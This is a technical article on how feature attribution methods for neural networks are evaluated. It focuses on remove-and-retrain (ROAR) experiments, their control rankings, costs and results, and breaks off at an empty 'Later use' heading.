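# Remove-and-retrain and planted-signal tests of feature attribution methods

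## What feature attribution methods do and why they are hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a table. Researchers have published dozens of such methods. The scores are estimates and can be wrong, and two kinds of test are meant to measure how wrong they are. Remove-and-retrain tests delete the top-scored features from the data and train the model again. Planted-signal tests add a signal that the model is known to use and check whether the method finds it.

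A neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes computes a score for each class. Given a photograph of a gazelle, an attribution method assigns every pixel a number for its influence on the "gazelle" score. A saliency map displays these numbers as a picture, with brighter pixels for higher numbers. If the animal is bright, a viewer will conclude that the network recognised it, but if the grass is bright, the viewer will suspect that the network relies on the background. Real maps are often less clear. The opening example in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) is a gazelle map that is mostly speckle and only roughly matches the parts a person would pick out.

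*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where correct attribution would matter. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre that adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images. Far more of the centre's patients have cancer, so the timestamp predicts the label, and the network may learn to rely on it and ignore the tissue. If it does, a saliency map should show a bright patch in the corner.

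### The methods

In what follows, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, given an input $x$ with features $x_1, x_2$ and so on.

The gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it in the neighbourhood of any one image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

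$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means a tiny change in the pixel would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the values for all pixels.

A feature's gradient can be small at a point even when the feature contributed a great deal to the output. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As the single feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve has flattened by then, and its slope at 1 is only about 0.034. Judged by its gradient, the feature seems nearly irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire output.

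Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature contributes to the total. The method does not solve the problem of the flattened curve. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that if black has the value 0 in an image, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always get an attribution of zero, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

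Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which does deal with the flattening. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of a signal (for images, typically a black one), and the method accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt, \qquad g_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\ \text{at the point}\ x' + t\,(x - x')$$

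Here $t$ is the fraction of the line covered, so each feature's score is its change from the baseline times its average slope along the line. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. On the flattened curve, with a baseline of 0, the feature now gets the full 0.993.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, is a remedy for speckle. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map $M$, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

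$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples changed them little. Two variants change only how the maps are combined. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which changes the backward pass. Many image networks use ReLU units, which let positive values through and output zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any unit that output zero. Guided Backprop also discards every negative gradient at ReLU units, and the resulting pictures are crisp.

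Grad-CAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid $A^k$ by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map, enlarged to the size of the image, highlights a blurry region without pixel-level detail.

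LIME and SHAP need no gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. LIME switches parts of the input off at random, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, with more weight on the variants closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Features join one at a time, in some order, and the score of a feature is the average change in the output at the moment it joins:

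$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Computing the exact value takes $2^d$ evaluations, which is impractical for most models beyond about 20 features, so software usually estimates it from samples.

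These procedures compute different quantities, so they can explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why there is no answer key

The usual way to settle such a disagreement is to compare each method's output with the ground truth, which for attribution means independent knowledge of which features the model relies on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had this knowledge would not need to estimate it.

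In the X-ray example, someone who already suspects the timestamp can test it without an attribution method, by running the model on the same X-rays with and without the timestamp and comparing the predictions. Attribution methods are useful for finding artefacts that nobody has thought of, but, as Zhou and colleagues note, real data provide no known answer against which to check the methods in those cases. High accuracy does not show which features a model uses either, since it can reach the same accuracy through the timestamp or the tissue.

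A strange map is therefore ambiguous. If it highlights the grass around the gazelle, the method may have failed, or it may have worked and the model relies on grass. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of had this ambiguity, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any sound method should have. One axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop violate this axiom.

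Axioms rule out some attribution methods but do not single out one. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that a Shapley-style method also meets all of their conditions if averaging over several paths from baseline to input is allowed, and that it can disagree with Integrated Gradients. Their example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between the two. They call a preference between the methods "somewhat subjective", which seems right, so satisfying the axioms cannot replace evidence that a method's attributions are correct.

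A human-drawn outline of an object is a poor standard for checking attributions, because pixels outside the outline can matter to the classification. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) applied their own attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to networks that read handwritten digits. The method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. It gave high scores to some blank pixels outside the strokes of a handwritten 3. Those scores were sensible, because a 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, and inverting the top-scored blank pixels turned the 3 into an 8. Checking the scores against an outline of the digit would have counted those pixels as mistakes.

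### Faithfulness and plausibility

The outline measures plausibility, which is how convincing an attribution looks to people. Faithfulness is how well the attribution reflects what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg drew attention to this distinction in 2020, in work on language models. In the X-ray case, if the network relies on the timestamp, a map that highlights the tumour is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the corner containing the timestamp would be faithful, even though it would look like nonsense to a radiologist.

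Much of the early evidence for these methods was that their maps looked plausible. Smilkov and colleagues, citing the lack of ground truth, looked through 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the gradient or Integrated Gradients. But nobody had established that a correct map is smooth, as Zhou and colleagues object, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

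Guided Backprop is more worrying. It gave the sharpest maps in the SmoothGrad comparison, though it often failed on uniform backgrounds. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random values, Guided Backprop still produced visually similar maps, which Sarpong and Commey count among the strongest criticisms of the method. Maps that hardly change without the learned weights cannot contain much information about what the network learned.

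### The deletion test

Measuring faithfulness without a human judge requires using the model itself. The deletion test does this directly by removing the top-scored features from an input, rerunning the unchanged model and measuring how far its output falls. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly.

Bach and colleagues did this by pixel-flipping. Their digit images were almost entirely black and white, coded as 1 and −1, so they could delete a pixel by reversing its sign. When they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, the score for the correct digit dropped sharply, and eventually the network predicted another digit. When they started with pixels scored close to zero, the score fell much more slowly.

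A colour photograph has no such convenient opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, a paper that reached its journal in 2017, replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant square first, for 100 steps, or 15.7 percent of the image. Their summary figure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in score over the steps and over all images:

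$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the number of deletions, and a larger value is better. They also ran the test with the squares deleted in random order, and later tests kept this comparison. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which came from the same group, did best on all three image collections. The gradient did worse than random order on one collection, whose photographs were unlike those the classifier had trained on.

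The weakness of the test is that a photograph with random squares in it is also unlike anything the classifier trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score might drop because the image is unnatural, regardless of how important the deleted pixels were. This mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift, and Hooker and colleagues showed how large its effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a standard image network with 76.68 percent accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, while new networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

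Most of what a classifier needs was therefore still in the damaged images, and the old network failed largely because they were unlike the images it was trained on. The performance gap between the old and new networks is far too large to dismiss, though it doesn't measure the effect of this change in the images exactly, since a new network can learn cues that the old one ignored. The effect also may not cancel out when two methods are compared, because one may delete scattered dots and the other a solid patch, and a network may not be equally sensitive to both.

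Redundant inputs also cause problems for deletion tests, separately from distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues point to a model that computes a logical OR, so its output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each looks unimportant even though together they determine the output. If the test deletes them one after the other, the first appears useless and the second gets all the credit, and reversing the order reverses the result. The Shapley value would give each input one half, but the test would still count the credit given to the first input deleted as an error. This would happen even if all four combinations of inputs had been common in the training data. Photographs often contain such redundancy. If two gazelles are in the frame, covering one may barely change the score.

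Researchers have tried two ways around these difficulties. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which keeps the deletion but trains a new model on the altered data, so that training and test images match again. However, the model being tested is then no longer the one the attribution method explained. The other approach creates the missing ground truth, though only for data that experimenters have altered. They plant a signal in the data, such as a watermark on the images of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the attribution method highlights it.

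## How the remove-and-retrain test works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) at a workshop, and published the fuller *Benchmark* paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2019. Their reasoning was that if an attribution method has found the pixels that matter, a network that never receives those pixels, even during training, should classify badly. For one attribution method and one dataset, the procedure is:

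1. Train a network on the original training images.
2. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method, and sort each image's pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For each fraction $t$ of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, make a copy of the dataset in which the top $t$ of each image's pixels have the dataset's mean colour, a shade of grey.
4. On each altered training set, train new networks of the same architecture, starting from random weights.
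5. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the test images altered in the same way, average it over the networks, and plot it against $t$.

A lower curve is a better result for the method. Pixels are ranked separately for each image, so the procedure may delete a gazelle's horns in one photograph and a patch of grass in the next. It deletes single pixels, whereas the test by Samek and colleagues replaced whole squares. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, deleting 90 percent leaves about 5,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels.

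The two ends of the curve are the same for every method. With nothing deleted, the new networks match the original apart from chance variation between training runs. With everything deleted, all the images are the same grey rectangle, and a network can only guess, which on ImageNet's thousand classes gives 0.1 percent. Between these ends nobody knows how low a perfect ranking would bring the accuracy, since that would require knowing which pixels matter. Hooker and colleagues therefore only compare methods with each other, at the same fraction. If $A_t(g)$ is the accuracy after deleting the top $t$ according to method $g$, then $g$ beats $h$ at that fraction when

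$$A_t(g) < A_t(h)$$

### Why the network has to be new

Steps 1 to 3 apply an ordinary deletion test to a whole dataset. The test then adds retraining, which accounts for the gap described earlier. With a random 90 percent of the pixels deleted, the original network reached 0.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the retrained networks reached 63.53 percent. The original network also lost far more accuracy than the retrained ones at every smaller fraction.

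An accuracy of 0.5 percent also makes it very hard to separate good methods from bad ones at that fraction. If random deletion already brings the network close to guessing, a good ranking can barely lower accuracy any further. After retraining, accuracy has 63 points of room to fall.

Deleting a pixel is supposed to remove information, but a computer can only overwrite the pixel with another value, in this case grey. Hooker and colleagues argue that the new value is uninformative only if it occurs in the network's training data and has no connection with the label there. Ordinary photographs don't contain scattered grey dots, so a network trained on them has not learned to treat the dots as blanks and may respond to them as it would to a texture. In the altered images, the same grey appears in every class, so a network retrained on them can learn to ignore it. This argument applies only to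 the colour, because the positions of the grey pixels depend on the image and may still give hints about its class. Later critics examined this loophole.

### A trial on artificial data

To try the test where they knew the right answer, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. Each example has the form

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\,z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

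For each example, $z$, $\eta$ and the 16 entries of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The lists $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ also have 16 entries each, but these are drawn at random once and then fixed, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. The first four features therefore contain a weak signal from $z$, which decides the label. All 16 features contain the much stronger shared noise $\eta$, and each has a little noise of its own.

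They fitted a linear model by least squares and compared the correct ranking, a random ranking and the correct ranking reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible because it puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order lowered accuracy fairly quickly, as though the ranking had some merit. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 uninformative features, 75 percent of the total, had been deleted.

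Deleting uninformative features can hurt a model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows why with two features, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise. The second feature contains no information about the signal, but $x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers it perfectly, so the best linear model gives the features weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. If the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, a model can diagnose better by taking the patient's sex into account, even when the disease is equally common in both.

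The 12 uninformative features in the artificial data do the same job. Simple values for the two fixed lists make this easy to calculate. Suppose every entry of $\mathbf{d}$ is 1 and the four non-zero entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The best linear model then has weights, up to a common factor, of about 0.875 on each of the first three features, −1.125 on the fourth and −0.125 on each of the other 12. These weights sum to zero, so the shared noise cancels. If $r$ is the size of the signal in the model's output divided by the size of the noise (both as standard deviations), the model's accuracy is

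$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

With all 16 features in place, $r$ is about 1.94 and accuracy is 84.8 percent. Replacing six of the uninformative features with their mean, which is zero, leaves some of the shared noise uncancelled in the output, and accuracy falls to 64.4 percent. Replacing all 12 lowers accuracy to 57.7 percent, not far above chance, even though every informative feature is still there.

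A model refitted to the remaining features does much better, reaching 84.6 percent after six deletions and 83.3 percent after 12. By then its weights are in the proportions 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These also sum to zero, so the noise now cancels across the four informative features. The retrained curve is therefore almost flat up to 75 percent and falls only once informative features are deleted.

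The example also shows that the two tests measure different things. The original model depended on the 12 suppressors, and deleting them damaged it. They therefore deserve some credit if importance means influence on that model, but none if it means information about the label. Wilming and colleagues defend the second definition because a doctor who saw "sex" highlighted might wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease. Hooker and colleagues also assume the second definition in their trial, where they treat the four label-bearing features as the right answer. In the worked example, the upside-down ranking is bad on either definition, because each suppressor has at most a seventh of the weight of any informative feature. The ranking seemed reasonably good without retraining because the 12 small losses of cancellation added up in the same direction.

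### The control rankings

Real photographs have no correct pixel ranking to compare with, so Hooker and colleagues added two rankings that don't depend on the model. One puts the pixels in random order, regardless of the image. The other comes from a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that applies fixed weights to neighbouring pixels and gives a high value where brightness changes sharply.

An attribution method has access to both the image and the trained network, so it should beat both controls. If deleting its top pixels lowers accuracy no more than deleting random pixels, the method is no use for finding the pixels a classifier needs. The Sobel filter, an edge detector, is the other control because an attribution map can look convincing just by tracing the outlines of objects. If a method does no better than the filter, the test provides no evidence that its maps convey anything about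 the network.

On ImageNet, the retrained networks reached these accuracies after deletion by each control:

| Pixels deleted | Random ranking | Sobel ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65% | 72.89% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 71.94% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 71.61% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 70.56% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 65.94% |

Random deletion lowered accuracy more than deleting edges did at every fraction of pixels removed. The same was true on the other two datasets, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), except at 10 percent on Birdsnap. The random ranking is therefore the harder control to beat in practice.

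Doing worse than a random ranking counts against a method, but it does not show that the method's scores are noise. The reversed ranking in the artificial data did worse than random because it contained a lot of information about which features mattered, but in the wrong order. A method that does worse than random on photographs may likewise be systematically picking out pixels that a new network can do without. Random deletion also spreads its damage evenly over the picture, which few attribution maps would do.

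The random ranking also gives a rough estimate of the test's own error. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-scored pixels and greys out the rest. For a random ranking, keeping 10 percent of the pixels is the same as deleting 90 percent, so the two tests repeat the same experiment. On ImageNet the paired accuracies differ by at most 0.08 points. On Birdsnap, which has only 47,386 training and 2,443 test images, the largest difference is 0.88 points. Differences of less than a point between methods therefore mean little on Birdsnap but may be real on ImageNet.

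### Judging one model by training another

The attribution scores describe the original network, while ROAR measures the accuracy of new ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the test by considering both possible outcomes. If accuracy drops, the deleted pixels held information about the label that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels. Unfamiliar grey pixels cannot explain the drop, because the new network trained on them. If accuracy does not drop, either the deleted pixels were uninformative or the same information was available elsewhere in the image. Several copies of the same information could keep accuracy up until the last copy is deleted, which is one reason to test several deletion fractions.

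This argument is sound for the data, but it applies less well to the original network, which may have relied on pixels that a new network can easily do without. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Hooker and colleagues gave an example much like the X-ray timestamp. A digit classifier uses only decoy pixels in the corner of the image, and a faithful attribution method gives those pixels the top scores. When ROAR greys them out, the new network learns to read the digit itself. Accuracy hardly changes, so the method scores poorly even though it correctly identified the pixels the original classifier used. The reviewer wanted a clearer statement of what the test was meant to measure.

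*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which applies remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to tabular data, distinguishes the variables that matter to a model's accuracy, which ROAR is about, from those that matter to any one prediction.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes the same point using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another: the accuracy a new model can reach depends on how much the altered images still reveal about the label. ROAR therefore measures how well a ranking removes label information from a dataset. This result is evidence about the original network to the extent that the original and new networks rely on the same pixels. Such overlap is plausible when they share an architecture and a task, but ROAR does not test for it.

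### What the experiment cost

Each point on a ROAR curve needs its own dataset and its own training runs. Hooker and colleagues count 18 rankings, each applied at five fractions, in a "remove" and a "keep" version, on three datasets:

$$18 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 = 540 \text{ altered datasets}$$

They trained five networks on each altered dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs. (They name 17 rankings, made up of three basic methods in five forms each and two controls, which would give 2,550 runs.) A third of the runs used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. The 180 altered versions of ImageNet contain about 240 million images.

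The attributions also take a lot of computation. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) that a deletion test needs scores only for test images, or even a sample of them, while retraining needs scores for the training images too. On ImageNet, that means almost 27 times as many images. Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients with 25 steps from the baseline to the image, and their SmoothGrad versions averaged over 15 noisy copies of each image. Combining the two takes 375 backward passes per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet, before any retraining starts.

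Few later researchers have worked at this scale. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) leaves ImageNet out of its ROAR results because of the number of retraining sessions, and instead uses Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. The 2022 regression study applied ROAR to only two of its attribution methods, also because of the computation required. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible ways to measure faithfulness, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

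Cai and colleagues propose a faster version. They keep the top-scored pixels and, instead of training a new network, fine-tune only the final layer of the original one on the altered images. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. Fine-tuning only the final layer also partly answers the reviewer's objection, because the other layers are still those of the network that the attribution method explained.

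## What remove-and-retrain found

Hooker and colleagues ran the test on three basic attribution methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The methods mostly did worse than a random ranking, which all three should have beaten easily. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks retrained without each ranking's top 90 percent of pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

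| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

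On ImageNet, deleting the pixels that Guided Backprop scored highest left accuracy almost seven points higher than deleting random pixels did. The gap was widest on Birdsnap, where networks trained on only the tenth of each photograph ranked lowest by Integrated Gradients reached 60.30 percent accuracy, about six points below networks trained on whole photographs. Networks trained on a random tenth reached 38.12 percent.

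The three formulas have little in common, yet their results at 90 percent differ by at most about four points on ImageNet and Birdsnap and about five on Food 101. In an ordinary deletion test, without retraining, accuracy fell steeply, so all three seemed to work. The reversed ranking had given the same false impression on the artificial data.

### Exceptions at small deletions

Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random on every dataset and at every fraction. Their own figures contain an exception. With 10 percent of the pixels deleted, Guided Backprop narrowly beat random on all three datasets:

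| 10% deleted | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 60.11 | 80.66 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 58.47 | 80.06 |

These leads are small, but each is larger than the biggest difference between two runs of the same random deletion on that dataset (0.08, 0.88 and 0.24 points). The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random deletion every time, so random deletion did better in 42 of the 45 comparisons. The exception still matters because people reading a saliency map look at the brightest pixels and pay little attention to the order of the other 90 percent.

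The claim that the basic methods did no better than the Sobel edge filter is also a little too strong. Guided Backprop beat the filter in eight of 15 comparisons and the gradient beat it once, always by less than two points.

Plain SmoothGrad, which averages maps over 15 noisy copies of each image, often did worse than a single map. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 90 percent of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad of the gradient left accuracy at 65.02 percent, less than two points below the result with nothing deleted. Using a single gradient map, which takes a fifteenth of the computation, lowered accuracy to 56.08 percent. The maps that people found most coherent were thus among the worst on this test. Averaging did improve Guided Backprop at every fraction on every dataset, and the averaged version beat the random baseline at both 10 and 30 percent.

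### Two variants that beat random

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad start from the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad. If $g_j$ is a pixel's score in the $j$-th of $J$ copies and $\bar{g}$ is the average of those scores, the three methods compute

$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \bar{g}, \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} (g_j - \bar{g})^2$$

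VarGrad came from Adebayo and colleagues. SmoothGrad-Squared had not appeared in any paper, but it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code, so some people who thought they were using SmoothGrad were probably using the squared version.

Each variant works with any of the three basic methods, and all six combinations beat random deletion at every fraction on every dataset. On Birdsnap, deleting the 10 percent of pixels ranked highest by VarGrad of Guided Backprop cut accuracy from 66.65 to 38.63 percent. Random deletion had to remove 90 percent of the pixels to lower accuracy as much.

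The two variants give similar results because of a standard identity for the variance:

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \text{VarGrad} + \bar{g}^{\,2}$$

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad differ only by the square of the plain SmoothGrad score. Hooker and colleagues found that for many images this term is much smaller than the SmoothGrad-Squared score, so the two maps are almost the same. In 40 of 45 comparisons, the accuracies after retraining are within three points of each other. The largest gap is on Food 101 with 70 percent of pixels deleted, where SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient gives 38.88 percent accuracy and VarGrad gives 52.05 percent.

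Suppose a pixel's gradients over four noisy copies of an image are 3, −3, 3 and −3. Its SmoothGrad score is 0, because the values cancel, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. A second pixel has a gradient of 1 in every copy. SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared both give it 1, but VarGrad gives it 0. SmoothGrad therefore ranks the steady pixel first, and the other two methods rank the fluctuating one first.

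The example also shows that VarGrad is an odd measure of importance. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad of the gradient gives every feature a score of zero, even a feature that determines the whole output. This violates the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that a feature which alone changes the output must get a non-zero score. Coming top in remove-and-retrain (ROAR) on photographs evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will be useful on a linear model.

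Hooker and colleagues do not know why the two variants do so well. They tried squaring the basic methods' scores without any noise or averaging, which put all three slightly ahead of random. Guided Backprop gained 8.43 points with 90 percent of pixels deleted. But squaring alone still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared. They also noticed that both variants tend to delete whole objects, while the other methods delete scattered pixels. Later work showed that the shape of a deleted region affects the score by itself.

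Squaring changes a ranking only by removing the signs. In a signed ranking, pixels with strongly negative scores come last, behind those with scores near zero, so they stay in the image longest. Hooker and colleagues conclude that negative scores may matter as much as positive ones. This weakens the case against the gradient in particular, because the version that did worse than a random ranking was signed. The original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues uses the gradient's absolute value, which ranks pixels in the same order as squaring does.

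### The keep-and-retrain results

The results of keep-and-retrain are in the paper's appendix. With only the top-scored 10 percent of pixels kept, the retrained networks reached these accuracies, and this time higher is better for the method:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 37.24 | 68.13 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 44.81 | 69.08 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 57.51 | 78.82 |
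| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 62.64 | 82.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 62.59 | 77.31 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 63.25 | 55.32 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 53.38 | 55.03 | 74.24 |

Here the basic methods beat random in 44 of 45 comparisons across all fractions and datasets, after losing 42 of 45 in the removal test. On Birdsnap, a model retrained on the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients scores highest is 25 points more accurate than one retrained on a random tenth. The appendix shows that these methods can find informative pixels, although the main paper alone suggests that they cannot.

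Deleting the top 90 percent of a ranking is the same as keeping its bottom 10 percent, so the first table also shows a network's accuracy with only the bottom tenth of each ranking. For Integrated Gradients on Birdsnap, the top tenth gives 62.64 percent accuracy and the bottom tenth 60.30, compared with about 38 for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking are therefore much more informative than a random sample of pixels. Large negative scores at the bottom would produce this pattern and would explain why removing the signs helps.

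SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient behaves very differently on ImageNet, where keeping only its top tenth of pixels gives 63.25 percent accuracy, no better than keeping a random tenth, and keeping only its bottom tenth gives 11.09 percent. Its large lead at 90 percent deleted therefore shows that it ranks nearly useless pixels last, not that it ranks the most useful ones first. Only the variants built on Integrated Gradients beat random on all three datasets both with 10 percent kept and with 90 percent deleted, but they were the weakest of the six combinations in the removal test on ImageNet.

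The lowest figure in the ImageNet column, 53.38 percent for VarGrad, seems more likely to be a misprint or the result of a failed training run than a real effect. SmoothGrad-Squared, which is nearly the same method, scores almost ten points higher there. The two methods are within about a point of each other on the other datasets, and also on ImageNet once 30 percent of the pixels are kept. Even without that figure, VarGrad of the gradient would probably do no better than random on ImageNet.

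Hooker and colleagues give more weight to the removal test. They call keep-and-retrain "a poor discriminator between estimators" because its results fall in a narrow range. They infer that choosing which pixels to preserve is easier than choosing the pixels whose removal most harms the model's performance.

Keep-and-retrain does produce a narrower range of accuracies than removal. On ImageNet, leaving out the suspect figure, the attribution methods range from about 62 to 71 percent when a tenth of the pixels are kept, and from about 10 to 70 percent when nine tenths are deleted. But on Birdsnap the keep results range from 47.76 to 65.36 percent, a spread far larger than the differences between repeated runs. Keep-and-retrain also separates the three basic methods about as well as removal does, by 3.4, 5.1 and 5.0 points on the three datasets compared with 3.6, 4.2 and 5.2. Most of the removal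 test's extra range comes from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Cai and colleagues, who revived keep-and-retrain in 2025, object that this comparison mixes signed scores with unsigned ones.

A wide range also shows only that a test responds strongly to some difference between rankings, which need not be a difference in faithfulness. The argument about difficulty is better. Photographs are redundant, so many different sets of pixels can identify the object. A method passes the keep test by finding any one of these sets, but it has to find them all to pass the removal test. However, a faithful method can fail the removal test, as in the decoy-pixel example, because the retrained network learns to use other parts of the image. The keep test can instead pass a method that is not faithful. If the original network relies on two gazelles in a photograph, a method that misses one can still pass.

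Neither test should therefore be the default. Hooker and colleagues' removal results are good evidence that a pixel with a low signed score can still be important, but many readers would take the paper's abstract to mean that the highest-scored pixels are no better than a random selection, and the results are poor evidence for that.

### Later use

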